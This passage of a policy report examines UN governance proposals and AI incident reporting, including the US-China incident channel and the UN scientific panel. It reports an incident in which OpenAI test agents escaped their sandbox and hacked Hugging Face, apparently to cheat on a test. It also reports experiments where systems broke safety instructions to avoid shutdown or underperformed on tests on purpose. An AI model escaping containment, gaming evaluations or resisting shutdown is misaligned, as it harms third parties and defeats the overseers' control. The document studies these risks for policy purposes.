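Pandemics and other biological risks lost more importance than anything else on the list. Six years had passed since COVID-19, but the danger had not obviously shrunk, and AI may have added to it. Day had warned that people judge risks by their own experience, and the respondents seem to have done so. The UN cautions that the environmental risks that slipped down the list may only have become less visible, and that issues often lose funding when they lose attention. A ranking that shifts with public attention in this way repeats the bias that a long-term forecast should correct.

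The UN's importance score would be more useful if experts were asked about separate periods. It covers the whole period to 2050, so it cannot show whether a risk matters more in the long term than in the short term. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), which also draws on more than 1,300 experts, AI ranked 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten.

### The Futures Lab's scenarios

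Guterres wanted the Futures Lab to bring in outside experts, assess how major policies would affect the future, and report regularly on large trends and catastrophic risks. It would also help governments do this work themselves. Day noted in February 2024 that a UN Futures Lab Network already existed. Its best-known work is probably the four scenarios in the first Global Risk Report, which run to 2050 and draw on a computer model from the University of Denver.

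In the worst scenario, "Breakdown", governments abandon their climate commitments, ice shelves collapse, and countries with satellites and AI use them to gain power over the rest. In the best, "Breakthrough", a worldwide failure of cybersecurity threatens to cut off billions of people, but governments and companies fix it within hours. The two intermediate scenarios concern a disinformation campaign and a new pandemic.

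The scenarios may help officials imagine how one crisis leads to another. They are not evidence that cooperation works, because the level of cooperation in each was set in advance. The danger also differs between scenarios, so a reader cannot tell how much of the good outcome in "Breakthrough" is due to diplomacy and how much to a cyber failure being easier to repair than an ice shelf. Four versions of the same AI accident, with different levels of cooperation, would have been more useful to a government deciding what to prepare for.

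### A declaration without an envoy

*Our Common Agenda* proposed a Declaration on Future Generations that would spell out the duties of states and create a way to monitor how well governments dealt with long-term problems. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture, had adopted a declaration on the same subject in 1997, but finm and ab found no sign that it had changed anything.

Governments adopted the new Declaration in 2024 after months of argument over every sentence, according to the Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024). In the binding 1992 climate treaty, governments had already agreed that they should protect the climate for present and future generations. The UN therefore overstates the Declaration's novelty when it calls it the first international agreement to enshrine the protection of future generations as a shared goal. The Declaration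 creates no body to check whether governments act on it between reviews.

The Special Envoy might have done some of that checking. Guterres wanted the Envoy to represent people born over the coming century, work with the Futures Lab and consider what other institutions those people might need. Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations* reported that the Declaration recommended the appointment, but governments had only taken note of it. Guterres still went ahead, and on 7 October 2024 Guy Ryder, a senior UN official, told a conference in Hamburg that the appointment would follow "in the coming weeks", according to the United Nations University.

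According to *Paragraph 32(a)*, a United Nations page that tracks the organization's promises, officials had prepared a job description and a budget for a special envoy for future generations by the deadline of July 2025. The UN then put the appointment on hold because of its financial situation and its reform programme, UN80, pending further decisions by member states. The appointment was still on hold in late 2025 and does not appear to have been made since, so the post will probably be vacant when Guterres's successor takes office.

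The most ambitious of the five ideas was to turn the Trusteeship Council into a forum where states would discuss long-term risks and advise on the care of shared resources such as the oceans and the atmosphere. The summit left the Council unchanged, and giving it a new task would probably require amending the Charter. The Charter reserves seats for states that administer trust territories and for the Security Council's permanent members. Because no trust territories remain, without new membership rules only China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States would represent future generations. All five have nuclear weapons, and two of them lead in AI.

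### Why people not yet born might need a spokesperson

The argument for such offices starts from the idea that a life does not matter less because it comes later. Day argues that a person born next century should count as much as a neighbour, just as a person on the other side of the world does. Present decisions will affect future people, sometimes by determining whether they exist. Since they have no vote, an official whose job is to raise their interests would at least make it harder to overlook them.

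Some countries have tried to give future generations a voice in government. Wales, for example, passed a law in 2015 that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do, and it created a Future Generations Commissioner to advise and monitor them. The commissioner can review a public body's work and make recommendations, which the body must take all reasonable steps to follow unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another course. The body must also publish its response.

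The best-known test was a plan for a motorway around the city of Newport, costing well over a billion pounds. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, argued against it. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled the road, although the inspector who led the public inquiry had recommended building it. Howe may well have influenced the decision, but the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cited the cost and the environmental damage, which would have concerned him even without a commissioner. The example shows that such an office can take part in a major decision, but not that it changed the result.

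### Who could authorise one

An elected representative has authority because voters chose her and can remove her. People who have not been born cannot choose an envoy or tell her what they think, so an envoy who claims to speak for them might simply be presenting her own opinions as theirs. For instance, she might say that future people want AI development to slow down, when they might equally wish that it had gone faster and cured more diseases.

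Courts appoint guardians for small children who cannot choose one, and a parliament could do the same for future people. The United Nations University uses the word "guardians" for the offices in Wales, Hungary and Finland. A child can grow up and complain about her guardian, but future people will never meet theirs, so a narrow mandate is easier to defend than a broad one. An envoy needs no special insight to say that almost anyone born in 2090 will want a habitable planet and a society that has survived, whatever their politics, but would need a great deal to say how much economic growth they would trade for safety.

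Finland avoids most of the difficulty of representing future generations. Its parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, made up of ordinary members whose voters can remove them. The members don't have to claim a mandate from people not yet born, because their task is to study the future on behalf of current voters. A UN envoy would have weaker authority than either the Finnish members or the Welsh commissioner, since no parliament would have chosen the envoy and governments only took note of the post.

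### Whether present poverty should come first

Hundreds of millions of people lack enough food now. A government struggling to feed its citizens and repay its debts may see a UN office for future generations as a luxury for rich countries. Future people may also be richer than today's poor, as most generations since the industrial revolution have been richer than the one before.

Some arguments for the long term make this worry worse. Suppose a programme lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If a trillion people might live in the future and each counts equally, it saves another million in expectation, more than famine relief that would certainly save 100,000. The result depends almost entirely on the guess of a trillion future people. Day recognises the danger that such numbers could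 "swamp" the needs of the present, and he argues from the more modest premise that ending humanity or making later lives miserable would be very bad.

On that premise, the conflict with poverty relief is smaller, because many precautions also help poor people alive today. In the 2024 survey, respondents in sub-Saharan Africa ranked a new pandemic higher than those in any other region did, so concern about catastrophe extends beyond rich countries. An envoy's office would also cost very little compared with any aid budget. But some precautions do conflict with poverty relief. For example, releasing new AI models more slowly might reduce a catastrophic risk but also delay tools that would help a poor country's clinics. An envoy could argue for delay, but governments that answer to the people in those clinics should decide.

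### How easily governments can ignore advice

The record of national offices gives the most reason for doubt. Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001 that could comment on bills and ask for time to study them. When the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament did not replace him, and it later abolished the commission. Hungary elected a commissioner in 2008 who could investigate complaints about the environment. A new constitution that took effect in 2012 reduced the post to a deputy in the general ombudsman's office, with fewer powers. Giving such an office enough power that a government cannot ignore it may also give the government a reason to close it.

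The Welsh law is a partial answer, because a public body that rejects the commissioner's recommendations has to explain why in public. The body is still free to reject them, but journalists and opposition parties can use its explanation to challenge the decision. The General Assembly could ask governments to reply to a UN envoy in the same way, but it could not make them do so.

Wilson and Ware, in *Ensuring UN Resilience through a Special Envoy for Future Generations*, link their campaign for a UN envoy to efforts to create more such posts, with greater authority, in cities, countries and regions. These other posts may be the more useful half of their plan, because national parliaments decide what an AI company must do before it releases a model, and they can use the same law to require the regulator to answer objections from a commissioner for future generations.

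## Responding to a global emergency and reporting AI incidents

Once a disaster has begun, governments need to hear about it quickly and then decide together what to do. Guterres designed an Emergency Platform for making these joint decisions. States have barely started to arrange for quick reporting of AI disasters, although the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

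### How the Emergency Platform would work

The Emergency Platform is a proposed set of procedures for bringing governments and others together in a crisis too broad for any single agency. Guterres introduced it in *Our Common Agenda* and worked out the details in a 2023 United Nations policy brief, *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks*.

It would deal with "complex global shocks", meaning events that severely disrupt life for a large share of the world's people and spread from one sector to others. Guterres counted at least two this century, the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2022 jump in the cost of living. His list of possible shocks includes pandemics, accidents or attacks with a biological agent, large-scale disruption in cyberspace and a major event in outer space. The list does not mention AI, but a cyberattack by AI systems could qualify. Its final category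 covers anything unforeseen. A crisis confined to one region would not count.

The Secretary-General would decide when to convene the Platform. He would first consult the president of the General Assembly, the president of the Security Council where appropriate, the national authorities concerned, and the relevant agencies and international lenders. He would weigh how severe the crisis was, how far it reached, how many sectors it involved and whether an existing body could cope. Guterres attached no numbers to these factors, so no death toll or financial loss would trigger the Platform by itself. In 2021 he had wanted it "triggered automatically". The word "automatically" remains in the brief, but apparently means only that the Secretary-General would not need a new Assembly vote each time.

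He would also choose the participants, who might include willing states, UN agencies, the World Bank, regional organisations, companies, researchers and charities. Each would have to promise something that helped directly, such as money, technical assistance or a change of policy like lifting a ban on grain exports. Guterres wanted participants to answer for their promises but proposed no penalty for breaking them. UN agencies would lend staff from a roster drawn up in advance.

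Each Platform would run for a fixed period, which the Secretary-General could extend for as long as he thought necessary. He would report regularly to the Assembly. The brief does not provide for a vote to close a Platform, though the Assembly could presumably withdraw an authority it had granted.

Guterres had already done something similar without such authority. In April 2022 he convened a Global Crisis Response Group on food, energy and finance and recruited six heads of state and government to champion it. The Assembly welcomed the group a month later. The Platform would therefore mainly have saved time, because the staff and rules would be ready and his authority to act would be settled.

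### Sovereignty and the wording of the Pact

Critics saw the proposal as a transfer of power to an official whom voters had not elected. Norbert Häring's critical blog post *UN Secretary-General is asking for authority to call a global emergency* summarizes the complaint in its title. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers that they later kept, and under the proposal the same person would decide when the emergency began, who took part and whether it should continue.

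Guterres replied that the Platform would not be a standing body, and that each state would keep its sovereignty and the main responsibility for people on its territory. This addresses the fear of a new bureaucracy but doesn't fully answer the complaint, because he had asked for a standing *authority* that would outlast any one crisis. A better defence is that the authority would have given him very little power. Unlike a president who declares an emergency at home, who may be able to impose a curfew or seize property, the Secretary-General could only have invited governments to a meeting and asked them for promises, and they could have refused both.

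Governments still weakened the proposal. In the third revision of the Pact, which Norbert Häring quotes, they would have asked the Secretary-General to present protocols for "emergency platforms" for states to consider, so that draft already withheld the authority he wanted. In the final wording, reproduced on the United Nations' *Action 54(a)* page, they only ask him to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response to complex global shocks, "within existing authorities and in consultation with Member States". The final text does not mention a platform or give him new powers.

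According to the same page, UN officials set up an internal task team and wrote a short paper defining terms and surveying existing mechanisms, both due in the first half of 2025. They planned to consult governments in the last quarter of that year. No protocols appear to have followed. On 14 July 2026 governments met informally to take stock of the Pact. IISD reports that participants agreed its 2028 review was the time to turn its actions into measurable results. Over the preceding three days, AI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face, but this was not yet public.

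### What an AI incident report would contain

Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. If one escapes its limits, staff at the company running it are usually the first able to notice, because they hold the records of what it did. The company therefore has to warn its own government before that government can warn another state. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, made this point in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He said the US and Chinese governments would both need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

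Experts differ on where to set that threshold. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a hospital's network and left without damaging anything would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and says both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

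A low reporting threshold gives more warning, but it also produces more false alarms and reveals more secrets. Reporting that an agent found a way out of a secure network, for example, reveals to a rival what the agent can do. Triolo therefore thinks that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

Some domestic laws already set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. California gives developers of frontier AI 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 will allow 72 hours. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models on its market to report serious incidents without undue delay. None of these laws obliges the United States to pass a warning to another country. The Paris Call, a political statement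 covered with the AI summits below, includes commitments on alerts, but they are not legally binding.

Nuclear safety offers a more demanding model. The Soviet Union kept quiet about the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 until a Swedish power station detected the radiation. States then agreed on a treaty that requires governments to notify countries that an accident might affect. Such a duty would be even more important for AI, because a neighbouring country has no radiation to measure when an agent is loose inside a company's network.

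### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a visit by President Xi Jinping to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. They also created a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ slightly. The American text calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it, and schedules the next exchange "by November". The Chinese text refers to AI and schedules the exchange "in November".

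Neither text explains how the channel would work. The news site Arab48 reports that the White House did not name an agency to run it or specify which incidents would require its use. Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides were discussing uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, so the channel would most likely cover these.

Some headlines compared the channel to the nuclear hotline. When Washington and Moscow agreed on that link in 1963, they specified the cable route and the teleprinters. The United States and China have only agreed to have an AI channel, and there is no public sign that it has carried a message. The idea is still sound. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computer systems, Chinese investigators might trace the attack to the United States and think it was deliberate.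 A quick message that the company had lost control of the agents and was shutting them down could stop either side from retaliating, provided that the company had told Washington and that Beijing believed the message.

The channel between Washington and Beijing would do less for other countries, such as Australia, which is not part of the arrangement. On 23 September, two days before the announcement, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

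### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to gain an advantage on the test. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 servers and copied four private collections of code. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the hacking.

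| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Models under test reach the open internet | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents using an improvised message board; the test continues | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, whose staff detect and stop them | Hugging Face, but not whose agents they were |
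| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public and the US authorities |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report | The public learns of the May and June warnings |

Metz and Stone give the May date in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. At that point, OpenAI had nowhere outside the company to send the warning. The agents had not yet done the kind of damage Chan has in mind. Even Triolo's trigger might not have applied, because reaching the internet is not the same as breaking into someone's website. Only a duty to report escapes from a test environment would clearly have covered the incident. The EU's rules might not have helped either, since Constantin notes that they may not cover unreleased models.

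The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the attack, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. If OpenAI had been required to report the alert within 72 hours, a regulator would have received it by 30 June, eleven days before the agents broke in. A 15-day limit would have expired on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. The regulator might also have let the test continue, but someone outside the company would have had a chance to object.

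OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis at OpenAI's request, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The public therefore has only OpenAI's own account of the decisions in May and June, which outsiders have not checked.

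During the attack, a direct channel between Hugging Face and OpenAI would have been the most useful one. Hugging Face could see that agents were attacking it but did not know who had built them. OpenAI says that its security team also noticed unusual activity, and that Hugging Face had already started containing the attack when the two teams made contact. A list of on-duty contacts at each large AI developer, available to any organisation under attack, might have helped them make contact sooner. An intergovernmental channel would probably have been slower, and there would have been no obvious reason to use the one with China, because both companies are American.

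After OpenAI identified its models as the source of the breach, information about it spread mostly through ordinary channels. OpenAI told Business Standard that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities (*OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*). The agents had also used accounts on four other online services, and OpenAI (2026) promised to notify the owners of affected services directly. Other governments could read about the breach in the press. In September, the UN's Scientific Panel described it in a brief on the risks of AI agents, and on 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

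The Emergency Platform would hardly have helped at any of these stages. In May and June, the Secretary-General could not have convened anyone about a danger that only OpenAI knew about. In July, the damage was serious for Hugging Face but far too small to disrupt life for a large share of humanity, and existing security teams dealt with it.

The Platform would have been more useful if the same agents had disabled banks and hospitals in thirty countries. The Secretary-General could have brought together the developer, data-centre companies and the affected governments. He could have asked the developer to shut the agents down and share what it knew about detecting them, and asked richer states to send specialists. He would still have been too late to stop the attack itself. The agents did much of their work at Hugging Face within 13 hours, about as long as the Secretary-General might need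 just to consult everyone on his list. The Platform is better suited to the following weeks, when hospitals need money and equipment and governments are tempted to blame one another.

### Countries without a response team

Hugging Face had a security team, and its own AI agents helped detect the intrusion. But when it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked its requests, so it turned to a Chinese model, Business Standard reports. OpenAI later gave it access to a programme that supplies trusted defenders with more capable tools.

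A health ministry in a poor country would probably have none of this. According to Head Topics, Gill's count of 500 response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones comes from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). High-income countries have roughly 1.4 billion people and low-income countries about 650 million, so there is about one team for every 3 million people in high-income countries and one for every 110 million in low-income ones. There are about 25 low-income countries, so most of them must lack a team of their own. The count does not measure the teams' size or skill, but skill is unlikely to close a gap this wide.

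Better reporting alone would not help these countries much. An alert that agents are breaking into hospital networks is useful only if someone can disconnect the right machines, restore the records and find out what the agents took. A lack of this capacity can also delay the warning, since an organisation cannot report an intrusion it does not notice.

The roster in Guterres's brief covers staff who would help run the Platform, so it would not fill this gap. A second roster could list specialists whom governments and companies are prepared to lend to a country under attack, and the AI tools they would bring. The next Secretary-General could ask for volunteers under existing authorities, without waiting for the Pact's review in 2028.

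## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

Most governments learned about the Hugging Face breach from the press, and few employ anyone who could judge how serious it was. The UN now offers them expert advice through the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and a yearly meeting to discuss it, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. An advisory group convened by Guterres proposed both in 2024, and governments committed to them that September in the Global Digital Compact. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), adopted without a vote as Resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, set out how they would work.

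### Who sits on the Panel

Anyone could apply to join the panel through an open call in the autumn of 2025, which drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Governments could also nominate candidates. The Secretary-General had to give these nominations "due consideration" but did not have to choose them. He picked 40 people, with no more than two from any one country or employer and none from the UN's own staff. The 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members.

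The General Assembly then voted on the list as a whole. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate, who had asked for the recorded vote, called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated, citing his links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. With only one vote on the list, Ukraine could not oppose him without withholding its support from the other 39.

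Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. In March 2026 they elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Gill's office coordinates the secretariat, but UN officials neither direct the research nor approve the findings.

The rules on conflicts of interest are less complete. Candidates had to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require anyone to publish them, although it calls for donors' contributions to the Panel to be public. This matters because some members work for companies whose products the Panel assesses, such as Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind. Excluding such people would deprive the Panel of knowledge that few academics have, so publishing their interests seems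 a better remedy.

### What the Panel may and may not do

The Panel reviews existing research and has no power to inspect a laboratory or demand a company's records. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe how aviation regulators handle accidents but cannot tell governments to copy them. It must submit one report a year to the Assembly, may add shorter briefs on subjects it chooses, and can brief the Assembly up to twice a year. A transcript from the United Nations (2026) records one such briefing on 19 June.

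The Panel and the Dialogue do not cover military AI. A June 2025 draft, the second revision of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), used the words "non-military domain" in its opening lines to describe the scope of the Compact. The final text applies them to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and adds that these "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes". The Panel could therefore study the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but probably not similar agents that escaped from a defence ministry. It also cannot assess the use of AI in the command of nuclear weapons, one of the clearest ways AI could contribute to a catastrophe.

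The Assembly has some control over the Panel through the review of the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027, when governments may decide whether the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue should continue. The Panel could lose its mandate if it angers enough governments, even though it is formally independent.

### The Preliminary Report

The Panel published a preliminary first report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. In a press release, it promised a comprehensive report in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

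The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concludes that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level scientific reasoning, rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to about 95 per cent. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, a test can no longer show which one is more capable. Models may also have memorised published answers, or may recognise that they are being tested and deliberately underperform. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share.

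If AI systems have memorised test answers, their rising scores overstate progress. The Panel has other evidence, including a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. However, this is a single study and covers only one kind of work.

The Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence of cases in which they do not. In laboratory experiments, some systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The lack of a guarantee is weak evidence of danger by itself, because engineers cannot guarantee that an aircraft will not crash either. But engineers can estimate how often aircraft will crash, and nobody can yet estimate how often AI agents will fail to follow instructions.

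Much of the report is about how unevenly AI is distributed. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models, those in China 35, and those elsewhere 13. Companies built 91 per cent of notable models, so they decide most questions about safeguards and release. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the staff to assess a frontier model. Their dependence on models built elsewhere is partly a safety problem. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and a safeguard designed for American users may not detect a fraud that uses mobile money in East Africa.

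The benefits depend on local conditions too. AI helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. This saved thousands from blindness because a network of clinics could treat those who needed it.

The report's treatment of jobs is less convincing. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel takes the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only the youngest workers, so part of the gap could come from comparing different groups of workers.

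### The brief on losing control

On 21 September, two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident. In the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a case counts as loss of control if people cannot reliably steer, limit or halt a system that acts on its own. Bengio named three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. All three were present in July. The agents set out to cheat on a test, they were skilled at hacking, and the network meant to hold them had a way out.

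A misaligned goal is one that conflicts with what the user wants. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief on why this differs from an ordinary error. A system that gives a wrong answer out of ignorance improves as it learns more, but one that pursues the wrong goal becomes more dangerous as it gets better at planning.

The Panel considered two explanations for the incident. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, in which case the familiar remedies are stronger isolation, better password protection and closer monitoring. The more troubling one is that current training methods lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they are doing. An agent rewarded for high scores may learn to get them in ways its designers never intended, or to interfere with the scoring itself. A single incident in which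 both the training and the security failed cannot show how much each contributed. Testing agents trained by a different method in the same insecure network would help separate the two, but only OpenAI could easily do that.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's page for its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* lists the brief's sources as disclosures by the two companies, METR's investigation and wider research. METR's investigation covered only one week in July, so the Panel had only OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings, which is another weakness in the evidence.

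The Panel did not claim that humans had lost control, and it gave no probability or date for a severe case. One incident is not enough to support its statement that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Several members were more careful at an event in New York that day, according to *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (AFP, The Straits Times, 2026). Barral said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", and Bengio distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can plausibly extrapolate, on which experts still disagree.

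The most useful finding for international policy is probably that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This finding supports sharing reports across borders, and it holds whichever explanation of the July attack is correct.

### Who approves the words

The new panel and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) write their reports in quite different ways, although SpaceDaily's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) likened the two bodies. The new panel more closely resembles the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. The British government commissioned that report, and the first full edition came out in January 2025.

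| | UN Scientific Panel | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed | Hundreds of scientists, mostly nominated by governments | More than 100 experts under one chair |
| Role of governments in the text | None | Approve the summary line by line | Nominees of about 30 governments comment, but the writers decide |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI | Climate change, its effects and possible responses | Risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them |
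| Frequency | Yearly, with briefs in between | Every five to seven years, with special reports in between | Yearly, with shorter updates |

IPCC scientists draft a summary for policymakers, and delegates from all member governments meet to review it sentence by sentence. Delegates may ask for changes, and the scientists can refuse any that contradict the underlying chapters, but a sentence stays in only if no government holds out against it. The advantage is that governments cannot easily disown a text their own delegates approved.

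Winning governments' approval can require large cuts. At a meeting in Berlin in 2014, delegates removed almost three-quarters of a passage on international cooperation because one government or another was uncomfortable with the wording, according to Robert Stavins, an economist who had led work on that chapter. Governments also don't always stand by what they have approved. In October 2018 they approved a summary on the effects of 1.5 degrees of warming, but two months later the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report at the UN climate talks.

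Line-by-line approval by governments would work badly for AI. The Panel could hardly have assessed the July attack by September if 193 governments had needed to agree on each sentence, and the governments with the most to lose would have been those whose companies build the systems. But governments can more easily ignore a text they had no part in. The Panel could adopt another IPCC practice by inviting written comments on its drafts and publishing them with its replies. Governments could then comment without being able to block the text, and outsiders could see who had objected to what.

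The Panel should also say more about disagreements among its members. When the Assembly appointed the Panel, the British delegate asked it to settle how it would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish the rules. The Preliminary Report includes a disclaimer that it represents a "broad consensus" and that no member need endorse every point. Readers therefore cannot tell how many members rejected a particular finding.

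### Two reports on the same risks

The Panel and the International AI Safety Report overlap most on the dangers of frontier AI. Both draw on published research, discuss models that recognise when they are being tested, and describe the "evidence dilemma" that policymakers face. Because they share a chair and much of their literature, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be. If the experiments on AI systems that resist shutdown turned out to be misleading, for example, both reports would probably be wrong in the same way.

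The Panel and the Safety Report could still check each other's work where their authors differ. The Panel has members from Burkina Faso, Iran and Saint Kitts and Nevis, among others, so it is better placed to notice when a safeguard fails in languages other than English. The Safety Report has a larger team and a narrower subject, so it can examine technical claims in more depth. If the two reached different conclusions about the same experiment and both explained their reasoning, a government would learn something from the difference.

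There is also an argument for keeping both the Safety Report and the Panel in case one of them ends. The Safety Report depends on the goodwill of its supporting governments, and the Panel depends on a mandate that the Assembly will soon review. Merging them would save some money and experts' time, but it would leave governments with only one source, which a single political decision could shut down.

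### Why the Dialogue ends in a summary

The Global Dialogue is open to all governments and to participants from outside government. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside another UN conference. The resolution requires each meeting to include a presentation of the Panel's annual report, a segment for ministers and other senior officials, and thematic discussions. The Assembly's president appoints two ambassadors as co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and afterwards write a summary in their own name.

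Governments do not negotiate the co-chairs' summary. Two days would be far too short for that, as the Pact for the Future showed. A government therefore cannot hold up the rest of the text over a sentence it dislikes, and the co-chairs can record disagreements instead of looking for wording that hides them. However, the areas of convergence they identify are only their judgement, and a government can later say that it never agreed.

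This format also makes it easier for reluctant governments to attend, because they risk nothing by doing so. The UN says the Dialogue is not "a regulatory or enforcement body".

### Geneva, July 2026

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reports that the co-chairs had invited governments and others to apply to lead the thematic discussions. These covered the effects of AI on society and the economy, the gap between countries, the safety and interoperability of AI governance, and human rights and oversight.

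Sources differ on how many people attended the Global Dialogue. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the co-chairs' figures of more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, including over 60 ministers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the same number of people but more than 170 countries. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reports around 4,000 people from more than 170 countries. Two other large technology conferences took place in Geneva that week, and some counts may include people who registered but spent their time elsewhere. Even by the lowest country count, more than four-fifths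 of UN members sent a delegation.

With so many participants, each has little time to speak. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists a programme whose first morning had one hour for the Panel's report, two for governments and one for everyone else. If each of 163 delegations had spoken for one minute, they would have overrun the governments' two hours by 43 minutes.

The written contributions may be more informative. The UN received more than 1,500 from organisations and individuals in the months before the meeting. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), most groups put safety first, but governments alone gave top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, data, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI. The UN did not survey a representative sample, and most of its members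 are developing countries, so the governments' ranking may simply reflect how many of them represent developing countries.

A country can build AI capacity and improve safety at the same time, for example by training engineers to test AI models in its own languages. If it spends the same money on AI tools for its tax office, it gains capacity but possibly also some new risks. The ranking does not show which kind of capacity governments had in mind.

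*UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (EIN Presswire, 2026) reports that the UN also claimed a consensus for continuing the process, because more than 500 contributors had asked for it. That is about a third of the total, which hardly amounts to consensus, although those who didn't raise the point may have had no objection.

### What the co-chairs found

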